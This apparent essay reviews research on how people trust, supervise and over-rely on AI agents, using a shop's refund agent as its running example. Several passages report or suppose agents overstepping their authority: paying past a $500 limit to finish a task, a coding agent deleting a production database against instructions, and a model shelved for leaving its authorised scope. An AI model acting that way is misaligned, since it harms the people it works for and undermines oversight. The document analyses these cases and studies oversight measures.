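Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared reactions to three chatbot errors. Their 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong. In another, Alice said she enjoyed problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In the third, it gave her a reference to an article that didn't exist. The chatbot always apologised and corrected itself.

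Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the factual error than after the biased suggestion or the invented reference. Their willingness didn't differ significantly between the biased suggestion and the invented reference.

Ashktorab and colleagues label this measure "future use intention", but participants rated a statement about trusting the next response. Participants also rated a statement about whether they would stop using the chatbot, but the researchers combined that rating with one about anger, and the combined score didn't differ significantly between the errors (p = 0.08). The experiment is therefore better evidence about trust than about reliance. It also used only one story for each kind of error, so participants may have been reacting to the story's subject or to how much trouble the mistake caused Alice.

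Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but for the biased suggestion they preferred an empathic apology. The experiment had no version in which the chatbot corrected the error without apologising, so it doesn't show that apologising restores trust.

### Ability and integrity

Some errors suggest that an agent couldn't do the job, and others that it broke the rules. Among people, trust can be much harder to recover after a breach of integrity than after a failure of ability. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked participants to judge a job candidate accused of past misconduct. Apologising repaired trust better than denying responsibility when the accusation was about competence, but denial worked better when it was about integrity.

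Their explanation is that people weigh the two kinds of evidence differently. An incompetent person can't easily produce excellent work, but a competent one can have a bad day, so a success is stronger evidence about ability than a failure is (unless the task was very easy). Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, so a dishonest act is much stronger evidence about integrity than an honest one. By apologising, the candidate admits to the dishonest act.

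This can be sound reasoning. Suppose money goes missing from an honest clerk's till in one week in 1,000, and from a dishonest clerk's in one week in 10. If the manager starts with a 50% probability that a clerk is honest, a week with nothing missing raises it only to 53%, but a single loss lowers it to 1%. The clerk would then need about 44 clean weeks to get back to 50%.

People may not judge machines this way. A refund agent can't be tempted to steal, and Lee and See replace integrity with "process", meaning whether the automation works in a suitable way. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, about 39% of the explanations described chatbots as mere code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use them. Someone who holds the vendor responsible might distrust all of its products after a breach.

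The biased suggestion to Alice is the closest error in that experiment to a moral failing. It lowered trust more than the wrong reservation time did, but not detectably more than the invented reference, and 40% of the comments on it described it as a minor error. This is only weak support for the idea that breaches of integrity reduce trust in machines more than other errors do, since biased advice doesn't break any instruction from the user.

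### Agents that exceed their authority

Breaches of instructions are worth taking seriously even if the agent isn't treated as a moral being. If the refund agent miscalculates a gift-card refund, the manager learns that it can get gift-card refunds wrong. But if it sends a $600 refund without asking a supervisor, even when the customer was owed exactly $600, she learns that it doesn't always follow her $500 rule. She then has to wonder whether it will follow every other rule that exists only in its instructions, including the ones on identity checks and customers' addresses.

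How much she should conclude depends on the cause. The agent may have thought the limit applied to each item rather than the whole order, in which case clearer wording might be enough. Or the rule may have dropped out of the text the agent was working from. It is more worrying if the log shows that the agent noted the limit and paid anyway to finish the job. Rewording the rule would then probably not help, and the agent might break other rules that keep it from finishing a task.

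In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database even though its instructions forbade this. The error was a breach of instructions rather than a lack of ability in the usual sense. One incident doesn't show how often coding agents break instructions, but it does show that an instruction alone doesn't reliably protect critical data.

Developers can treat staying within authority as a condition for release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision was based on what the model might do without permission rather than on poor task performance. It is a poor guide to how ordinary users react to a breach, since a developer has far more evidence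 than they do and also has to consider harm to people who never chose to use the model.

### Reaching the goal by permitted steps

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, build permission into the definition of reliability. They call an agent capable of a task if at least one sequence of actions open to it reaches the goal. A sequence is reliable if every action in it satisfies all the applicable conditions, such as using only permitted data and tools, staying within budget, getting any required human approval and leaving a record for auditors. If the agent delegates part of the work to another agent, it can't pass on wider permissions than it has. The definition of reliable capability combines the two:

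An agent is reliably capable of a task if at least one sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal.

By this definition, the $600 refund fails because the agent broke its instructions, even though the customer got the right amount. The reply telling a bereaved son that his mother must contact the shop herself also fails, because the agent followed its identity rule without achieving what the shop wanted.

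The definition sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that reaches the goal by permitted steps once in a hundred attempts and breaks the rules in the other ninety-nine still counts as reliably capable. Tripathi and colleagues can focus on whether a permitted route exists because they propose software that checks each action before it happens. A manager without such software also needs to know how often the agent takes that route.

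She can get this by counting an attempt as a success only if the result is right and every step was permitted. Suppose the agent gets 98% of refunds right but skips the identity check in 3% of those. Its success rate is then 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%. If a skipped check costs the shop as much on average as a wrong refund, the agent falls short of the 97% needed for live mode. A manager who looked only at whether the refunds were right would have approved it.

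## How judgements about an agent carry over from task to task

The company that sells the shop its refund agent may offer the same agent for exchanges and for writing product descriptions. If the descriptions turn out badly, the manager has to decide whether to trust the agent less with refunds. The argument for judging an agent by its own domain implies that she shouldn't, provided the descriptions have nothing to do with refunds. In experiments, people often let an agent's performance on one task affect how much they trust it with another, and sometimes they have good reason to.

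### Choice independence

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) describe a principle called choice independence in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Under this principle, someone who would delegate task A to an AI that is good at both A and B should also delegate A to an AI that is just as good at A but bad at B. The principle comes from expected utility theory, in which a person who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after the same third gamble is added to both.

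It applies only if performance on B is not evidence about performance on A. It also assumes that the person can delegate each task separately at no extra cost. Suppose the agent costs $3,000 a month and is expected to save $2,000 on refunds and $2,000 on exchanges. If the manager finds that it can't do exchanges, she should cancel it. She would then stop delegating refunds because of a failure at exchanges, even though her opinion of its work on refunds hasn't changed.

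### Forecasting for two crops

Erlei and colleagues removed such costs and asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. The amount depended on sunshine, temperature and wind. The researchers told participants to focus on wind and ignore temperature for the easy crop, but participants had to work out the rule for the hard crop themselves.

Participants first saw 20 past rounds with the AI's predictions and errors for both crops, then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In ten further rounds, they made their own predictions and chose, separately for each crop, whether to use the AI's prediction instead. Each prediction earned 35 coins, minus one for each point of error. The researchers randomly picked one of these ten rounds and paid participants for it.

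The AI was either as good as possible at both crops or systematically wrong about one of them. The crops' needs also varied unpredictably, with either small variations every time or large ones in a fifth of rounds. These are the shares of predictions that participants delegated when the AI was as good as possible at the crop in question:

| Crop | Unpredictable variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
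|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both versions. The evidence is slightly weaker for the version with rare variation, where the drop was significant in the corrected regressions only after adjustment for numeracy and attitudes to risk.

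With small variations, this carry-over cost participants about 5 coins for each prediction they kept, because their own predictions for the easy crop were off by 7.8 points on average and the AI's by 2.5. Caution doesn't seem to justify the carry-over. Participants had seen the AI forecast the easy crop about 30 times without a large error, so they could be fairly confident that the chance of one was below 10%. Even if the AI had made a 24-point error in one round in ten, its average error would have been under 5 points, still lower than theirs.

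Some participants seem to have misjudged the AI, while others seem to have acted against their own estimates of its accuracy. With small variations, those who saw it fail on the hard crop also became less confident in its predictions for the easy one. With rare variations, their confidence and their estimates of its accuracy didn't change significantly, but they still delegated less. Many of the airline forecasters also bet against their own estimates.

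Errors on the easy crop had a less consistent effect. In one version, they increased delegation of the hard crop from 71% to 82%. In the other, delegation fell from 78% to 73%, but the change wasn't significant. The increase surprised the researchers and conflicts with both the ability model and the target-detection experiments, where errors on easy trials lowered trust on difficult ones.

One possible reason is that these participants could see the AI's good results on the hard crop, which may have looked better next to its bad results on the easy one. Participants may also have been happier to hand over the hard crop once they had decided to keep the easy one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In the version where delegation rose, participants became more confident in the AI's forecasts for the hard crop, even though they rated the system as less reliable and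 trustworthy overall. Someone who looked only at the overall trust ratings would have wrongly expected delegation to fall.

Both tasks involved watering crops, so some participants may have formed a single opinion of how good the AI was at irrigation. People might find it easier to judge an AI separately on refunds and product descriptions.

### Constant errors and occasional large ones

The experiment also compared small, constant errors with larger, less frequent ones of about the same average size. When the AI was as good as possible at both crops, all its errors came from the unpredictable variation. Participants delegated the hard crop somewhat more when this variation was small and constant (78%) than when it was large and rare (71%). The difference became significant only after Erlei and colleagues adjusted for numeracy and attitudes to risk.

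Given people's preference for near-perfect forecasts, one might expect the opposite, because the AI was exactly right 80% of the time when variation was rare. But the variation also affected participants' own forecasts. When it was rare, they made worse predictions for the hard crop but were more confident in them. Four in five results fitted the hidden rule exactly, which may have made the rule look easier to learn than it was.

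The AI's systematic errors on the easy crop were either occasional, adding 24 points of error to half its forecasts, or constant, adding 10 to 14 points to all of them. Participants reacted more strongly to the constant errors. Those who forecast better than the AI let it make 10% of their easy-crop predictions when its errors were constant and 20% when they were occasional. The kind of error made no significant difference for the hard crop.

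This fits the preference for near-perfect forecasts, since an AI with occasional errors was still very accurate half the time. But errors that occur half the time are not rare, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that fails badly once in a thousand cases. The researchers also always paired the AI's constant errors with rare natural variation and its occasional errors with constant variation, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

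### Starting a new task with an old opinion

People in the crop experiment learned about both tasks at once, but more often someone uses a chatbot for one task and then tries it on another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults used a simulated AI for three tasks in random order: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

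Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200. In each round, participants either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry beliefs over when they should start afresh. However, some people are more optimistic about AI and would give higher estimates both times even if they learned nothing from the first task. Starting estimates were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The researchers checked that AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking didn't explain the carry-over, but they left general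 trust out of that check.

Comparing each person only with themselves reduced the estimate from 3 points to 0.4, which was no longer significant. The lower estimate is probably too low. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high guess will tend to finish it high too, then start the third task with a more typical guess. With only two comparisons per person, this pulls the estimate down.

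The random order of the tasks offers better evidence, because differences in general optimism can't easily explain its effects. A 10-point increase in the AI's actual accuracy on one task raised people's starting estimate for the next by 0.9 points. Having just done the picture questions rather than the grammar task would therefore raise that estimate by about 5 points. Some carry-over seems real, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

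Participants also had little idea which tasks the AI would be good at. Once the researchers accounted for the previous estimate, their starting estimates for grammar, travel and picture tasks hardly differed, although the AI's actual success rates ranged from 30% to 90%.

### Slow updating and self-confidence

A wrong starting estimate matters more if people are slow to correct it. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone who would go from 60% to 54% after one wrong answer is treating the 60% as if it rested on nine earlier results. In general, if a belief b rests on S imagined results, the first real result should change it by

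(result − b)/(S + 1),

where the result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For this person, a wrong answer gives −60/10, or −6 points, and a right answer gives +4.

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as this calculation implies. Someone who should have gone from 60% to 54% would typically have gone to about 57%. The estimates ranged from 47% to 52% of the full step, depending on how strictly the researchers excluded inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions. Even consistent answers are likely to be noisy, which may have made updating look slower than it was.

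Participants' delegation depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their beliefs about the AI. When Biswas and colleagues analysed both together, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If two clerks think a refund agent is equally accurate, the one with less self-confidence may therefore delegate to it more. Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence didn't predict delegation once beliefs about the AI were held constant, but their results contradict this.

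### Expecting AI abilities to go together

If people think an AI's abilities rise and fall together, it makes sense for them to carry a judgement about it from one task to another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested whether people expect abilities to be linked in this way more in AI than in other people. Their 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

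Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they themselves did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Participants who saw the scores learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they still expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. When the AI was weak overall, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, even though they had underestimated it at maths and video games.

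The participants' assumption that an AI's abilities correlate closely across topics may be more reasonable than the experiment suggests. Kelly and colleagues chose a language model separately for each topic so that the AI would match the human players on it. Participants could therefore have been judging several models as if they were one AI system, and abilities are less likely to correlate across several models than within one. The experiment shows that people expected close correlations and were slow to give up that expectation, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about AI systems in general. The language models also predate the current generation, so their scores are only of historical interest.

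### Which answers change people's minds

People don't carry every judgement over to every other task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one question to another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

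For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom probably wouldn't affect people's confidence in its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, so the full collection makes carry-over look more common than it is. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

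Vafa and colleagues use these generalisations to explain how a more capable model can do worse on the work people give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tests the first model and correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic. The user then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and assumes that it can do all of mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each kind, they give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. They give the second model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly.

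The second model has a lower success rate, but it does twice as much useful work. If a correct answer is worth $1, the second model is the worse choice only when each wrong answer costs more than $1.

The researchers then compared eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of real people's beliefs. When they assumed a user who delegates anything with at least a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 matched those beliefs best, scoring 0.569. It matched them worst when the assumed user demanded a 99% chance, scoring 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored highest at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

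That conclusion is rather strong for such a small gap. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident the simulated people were about questions the model got wrong. Their average confidence on those questions was roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The score's scaling also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for getting fewer questions wrong. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't cover newer models, although researchers could apply the method to them.

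An agent that can do one task can't necessarily do another that looks like it. Llama-2 70B solved a puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match, and people who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical one, but it got the second puzzle wrong.

### When carry-over is rational

Biswas and colleagues use no carry-over as their rational benchmark because they consider grammar, travel and pictures unrelated tasks. But participants believed the same AI was doing all three, and an AI that reads carelessly or ignores instructions in one task may do so in the others. How much someone should carry over depends on how strongly success on one task predicts success on another.

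Suppose success rates on tasks A and B have the same average m and the same spread across agents, follow bell curves, and have a correlation of ρ. If someone has seen an agent only on task B and estimates its success rate there at b, their best estimate for task A is

m + ρ(b − m).

A 10-point higher estimate for B should therefore raise the estimate for A by 10ρ points. If ρ is zero, choice independence holds and the estimate for B should not affect the estimate for A. If ρ is 0.3, the estimate for A should rise by 3 points, which is exactly the carry-over Biswas and colleagues found in their main analysis. They deliberately gave the AI very different success rates on the three tasks, but participants couldn't know this in advance.

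Direct evidence reduces how much anyone should carry over. Suppose agents average 85% on both refunds and exchanges, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5. The manager knows that her agent gets only 65% of exchanges right, so before she has seen it handle any refunds, she should expect 75% on those. If it then gets 85% of the refunds right in a trial, her estimate should change roughly as follows:

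| Refunds tested | Best estimate for refunds | Reduction because of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 80.4% | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 83.5% | 1.5 points |
| 1,240 | 84.9% | 0.1 points |

This is why carry-over is harder to defend in the crop experiment than in the one by Biswas and colleagues. The crop forecasters had already seen about 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, which were much better evidence of how it would do on that crop than its errors on the hard one. In the Biswas experiment, people about to try an AI on travel planning for the first time had only its record on other tasks to go on.

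If the manager knows why the agent failed, she can also predict its performance on other tasks more accurately than one overall correlation would allow. If it refused an exchange because it read 03/04 as 4 March, it will probably make the same mistake with refund deadlines, even if its refund record was good before any customer wrote a date that way. If its product descriptions are dull, she has little reason to worry about refunds. And if it can't process exchanges because the stock system keeps rejecting its login, she learns almost nothing about the agent from the failure.

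Results on other tasks become useful again when the agent changes and the refund trial is out of date. If the vendor replaces the underlying model and the agent's success rate on exchanges falls from 95% to 70% the next day, the manager has good reason to put refunds back into draft mode, even if none has gone wrong yet.

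## Rare and plausible errors, and ways to match reliance to reliability

Putting refunds back into draft mode protects the shop only if the clerks read the drafts. If the agent hasn't made a foolish mistake for months, they may stop reading closely and approve a wrong refund that looks like any other. People can trust an agent too much because its errors are rare or plausible, just as they can trust it too little because its errors look absurd.

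### How success reduces checking

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Automation bias means following its wrong advice, or missing a problem because it gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't eliminate it. A clerk who approves refunds while answering the phone is therefore a worse safeguard than one who only approves refunds, however experienced she is.

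Improving an agent can increase the number of errors that get past its reviewer. Suppose the refund agent is 90% correct, so it makes 200 mistakes in 2,000 decisions a week. The clerk catches 90% of them, and 20 wrong refunds go out. The vendor then improves the agent to 98%, which reduces its mistakes to 40 a week. But the clerk gets used to approving everything and catches only 9 of them, so 31 wrong refunds go out each week.

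The manager will probably not notice. She sees the clerk's corrections fall by 95%, from 180 a week to 9, but the agent's mistakes have fallen by only 80%. She may conclude that the clerk has time for other work, which would leave even less attention for the refunds.

The errors that remain are also likely to be worse on average. Someone skimming will still notice a $4,000 refund on a $40 kettle, but not a $450 refund to the wrong J. Martin.

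Checking less can still be the right choice. With the amounts used earlier, a careful $1 review of a 98% reliable agent prevents an average loss of only 65 cents, so the manager should drop it. Her mistake would be to keep paying $1 for a skim that prevents 16 cents of losses and believe that the refunds are still being checked.

Researchers can overlook this when they label behaviour as overtrust. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check that it had fed the cat, but calling might make them miss a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the researchers counted people who skipped the check as overtrusting. That label is fair if the cat might starve, but the robot's failure alone doesn't prove that people trusted it too much.

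### Following advice that looks right

Plausible errors can mislead people even when they are paying attention. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the language model GPT-4. The model made consultants faster and improved their work on product-development tasks that suited it. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI.

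The researchers chose that case because the model failed on it, so the result doesn't show that AI made the consultants worse at their jobs overall. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case. But newer agents have their own weaknesses, and their wrong answers may be harder to recognise.

People may also abandon their own correct judgements. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of twelve rounds, eight images flashed past, each marked as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told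 them that it could be wrong, but its advice was random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. These figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they had been right, but not enough to offset the bad advice. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 when they reversed an answer and 66 when they kept it.

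Participants relied too much on the robot given that its advice was random, but they had no good way of knowing that it was. If the robot had been as accurate as they were and had erred independently, each side would have been right in half of the disagreements, so reversing their choices would not have made participants less accurate on average. Such a robot would have agreed with them in about seven rounds out of twelve, and the random one agreed in about six. Without feedback, nobody could have told the two apart. Participants can fairly be criticised for assuming that an untested robot was at least as good as they were.

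People don't defer to machines on every question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot had any moral understanding, and none of those a robot advised mentioned following it blindly. But they gave their reasons in writing, and people can be swayed by an adviser they distrust. They may also think a machine is better at remembering a symbol than at weighing lives.

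### How people supervise coding agents

Laboratory participants use an agent for an hour at most, whereas programmers may work with one every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

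| User's experience | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sessions | Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% |
| About 750 sessions | Sessions with full automatic approval | Over 40% |
| About 10 sessions | Turns the user interrupts | 5% |
| More experienced | Turns the user interrupts | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users can refuse a bad step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong.

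The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more cautiously, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. An increase from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In about 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections.

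These data can't show whether the supervision was warranted. People who reach 750 sessions in a few months are probably those who found the agent useful early on, so the trend may partly reflect who stayed. They may also attempt harder work, which needs more interruptions, or may just have got round to changing the default setting. Above all, the study didn't count the errors that users missed. If users interrupt bad turns no more often than good ones, a higher interruption rate doesn't protect anyone. To find out, researchers would need experts to review a sample of sessions, mark the turns that went wrong, and compare how often users had interrupted those turns and the others.

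The study comes closest to this in a comparison among Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That suggests staff had less need to intervene, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The drop is less worrying when people can check the work before it takes effect, as programmers can by testing code before they release it, but there is no equivalent test for a refund once the money has been sent.

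Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The usage data don't establish that, but the company later tested approval more directly in an experiment.

### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve more than 97%.

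The company therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Complacency would produce this pattern, but selection might contribute to it. Testers who click through requests without reading them will probably reach their fiftieth request sooner and more often. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed. People protecting their own code may be more careful, though 25% of real interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

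"Auto mode", a classifier that approves or blocks each action in the user's place, stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it had let through. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands are hard for both to recognise.

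A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the comparison is incomplete without the share of harmless commands that the actual classifier blocks. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing auto mode as the new default for many of its customers.

Its figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

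People may pay closer attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but rejecting a plan on taste still requires reading it. The shop might likewise benefit more from a clerk who examines forty difficult refunds a day than from one who clicks through four hundred.

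### Telling people where an agent fails

A remedy for overtrust should help people tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, not just change how much they trust it overall. Suppose the refund agent gets 100 of 2,000 refunds wrong, and after a stern memo the clerks redo a random 30% of its drafts. They will correct about 30 wrong refunds but also redo about 570 right ones. If they knew that gift cards caused most of the errors, they could correct more refunds with far less work.

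Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this approach in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They told people who were judging reviews, satellite images or bird photographs how well an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve the accuracy of people and AI together, both by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better than they were. These results are stronger evidence of appropriate reliance than a change in a trust rating would be.

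The method fails when nobody knows the pattern, or when there isn't one. The shop can tell its clerks about gift cards, but it can't list every kind of odd request in advance. Clerks may also assume that everything missing from the list is safe, and the list may be wrong once the vendor changes the model.

### Showing the agent's confidence

An agent could instead flag its own doubtful cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that showing an AI's confidence helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but didn't improve the accuracy of their final decisions. They suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A clerk who learns that the agent is unsure about a foreign tax rule gains little if she doesn't know the rule either.

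An agent's confidence must also be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, and this was only weakly true of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. Suppose an agent handles 95% of refunds correctly and clerks check the 20% in which it is least confident. If its confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, the checked refunds would contain about 52% of the errors at the best discrimination score in those tests (0.75) and about 24% at the worst (0.54). A random 20% of refunds would contain about 20% of the errors. Even at the best score, clerks who left the high-confidence refunds unchecked would miss nearly half the errors.

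Explanations of how an AI reached its answer haven't proved a dependable alternative. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and a meta-analysis that found they had no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI.

### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute tested a simpler remedy in three experiments. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, using a rule about the proportion of dark and light cells. People can do this well on their own. An AI helped with the first 60 images, but it always made the same kind of error. Participants then classified 25 more without help, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

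In the first experiment, the researchers told 64 people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and 52 people that it was right 80% of the time, and gave 59 people no figure. People told the error rate followed wrong advice less often and picked up less of the bias than people told the accuracy rate, although the two statements mean the same thing. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people picked up, compared with no warning.

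The third experiment added a group who worked without the AI from the start. People with the AI made more errors than this group, even after a warning, so the best remedy for this task was to remove the AI. A warning is more useful when the agent does most of the work better than its user, because removing the agent would then do more harm than its errors do.

Warnings can also be too general to act on. "This agent can make mistakes" doesn't help a clerk choose between drafts. In the 2023 experiment, consultants who received a short training session on using GPT-4 did worse on the misleading case than those who had the model without training. The session may have made them overconfident.

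A warning that stays on the screen may also lose its effect as people get used to it. Sixty images take much less time than a year at a refund desk, so a company that relies on warnings should keep measuring how many errors its staff catch. It could plant a few wrong refunds among the drafts each week, as long as the payment system blocks them.

### Apologies, promises and updates

After an agent fails, its owner may want to restore trust in it. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared several ways of doing so with 300 participants, half of whom classified shapes and half animals. Participants could see whether the AI was right about familiar items, such as a cat, but had to decide whether to believe it about unfamiliar ones, such as a markhor.

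The AI was accurate, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or gave no message. Announcing an update restored trust most, raising it above its initial level. An apology was the next most effective, followed by a promise and no message, and a denial was the least effective.

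The AI was equally accurate in all five groups, so the differences in trust came from the messages alone. The update announcement raised trust above its original level, even though the AI was no more accurate than at the start and participants had since watched it fail. They may reasonably have expected an updated model to be better than the old one. But a vendor could announce an update that fixes nothing and probably raise trust just as much.

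News of an update is a reason for the manager to be less certain, because she tested the old model. An announcement helps her match reliance to reliability if it says what changed and includes new test results. An apology can't do this, although it may stop an annoyed customer from abandoning a service that is usually right.

People who can't check an agent's work depend on other clues, such as how well it does on work they can check. In a study by Pareek and colleagues, when the AI got familiar items wrong, participants also agreed with it less on unfamiliar ones. The researchers point out that this clue helps only if the AI's accuracy is similar on both. If an update fixes the AI's errors on familiar animals like cats but not on unfamiliar ones like markhors, people will start trusting it again on the animals they can't judge.

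### Widening authority step by step

The manager can also give the agent a little authority at first and more as its record of checked results grows. The arithmetic of testing supports this approach more than experiments on users do. A low payment limit caps the cost of most errors, so a lower success rate and a shorter trial are enough.

Suppose each correct refund saves $4 and, to be cautious, each error loses the full payment limit plus $10 in handling. The formula for live mode then gives these requirements:

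| Payment limit | Success rate needed | Error-free cases needed to show it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 88.2% | 24 |
| $100 | 96.5% | 84 |
| $500 | 99.2% | 384 |

After 24 clean cases, the agent can handle refunds of up to $20 live, while larger ones stay in draft mode until the agent has built a separate record on them. Refunds of $300 may involve different products and more fraud, so a long record on $20 refunds is weak evidence about them.

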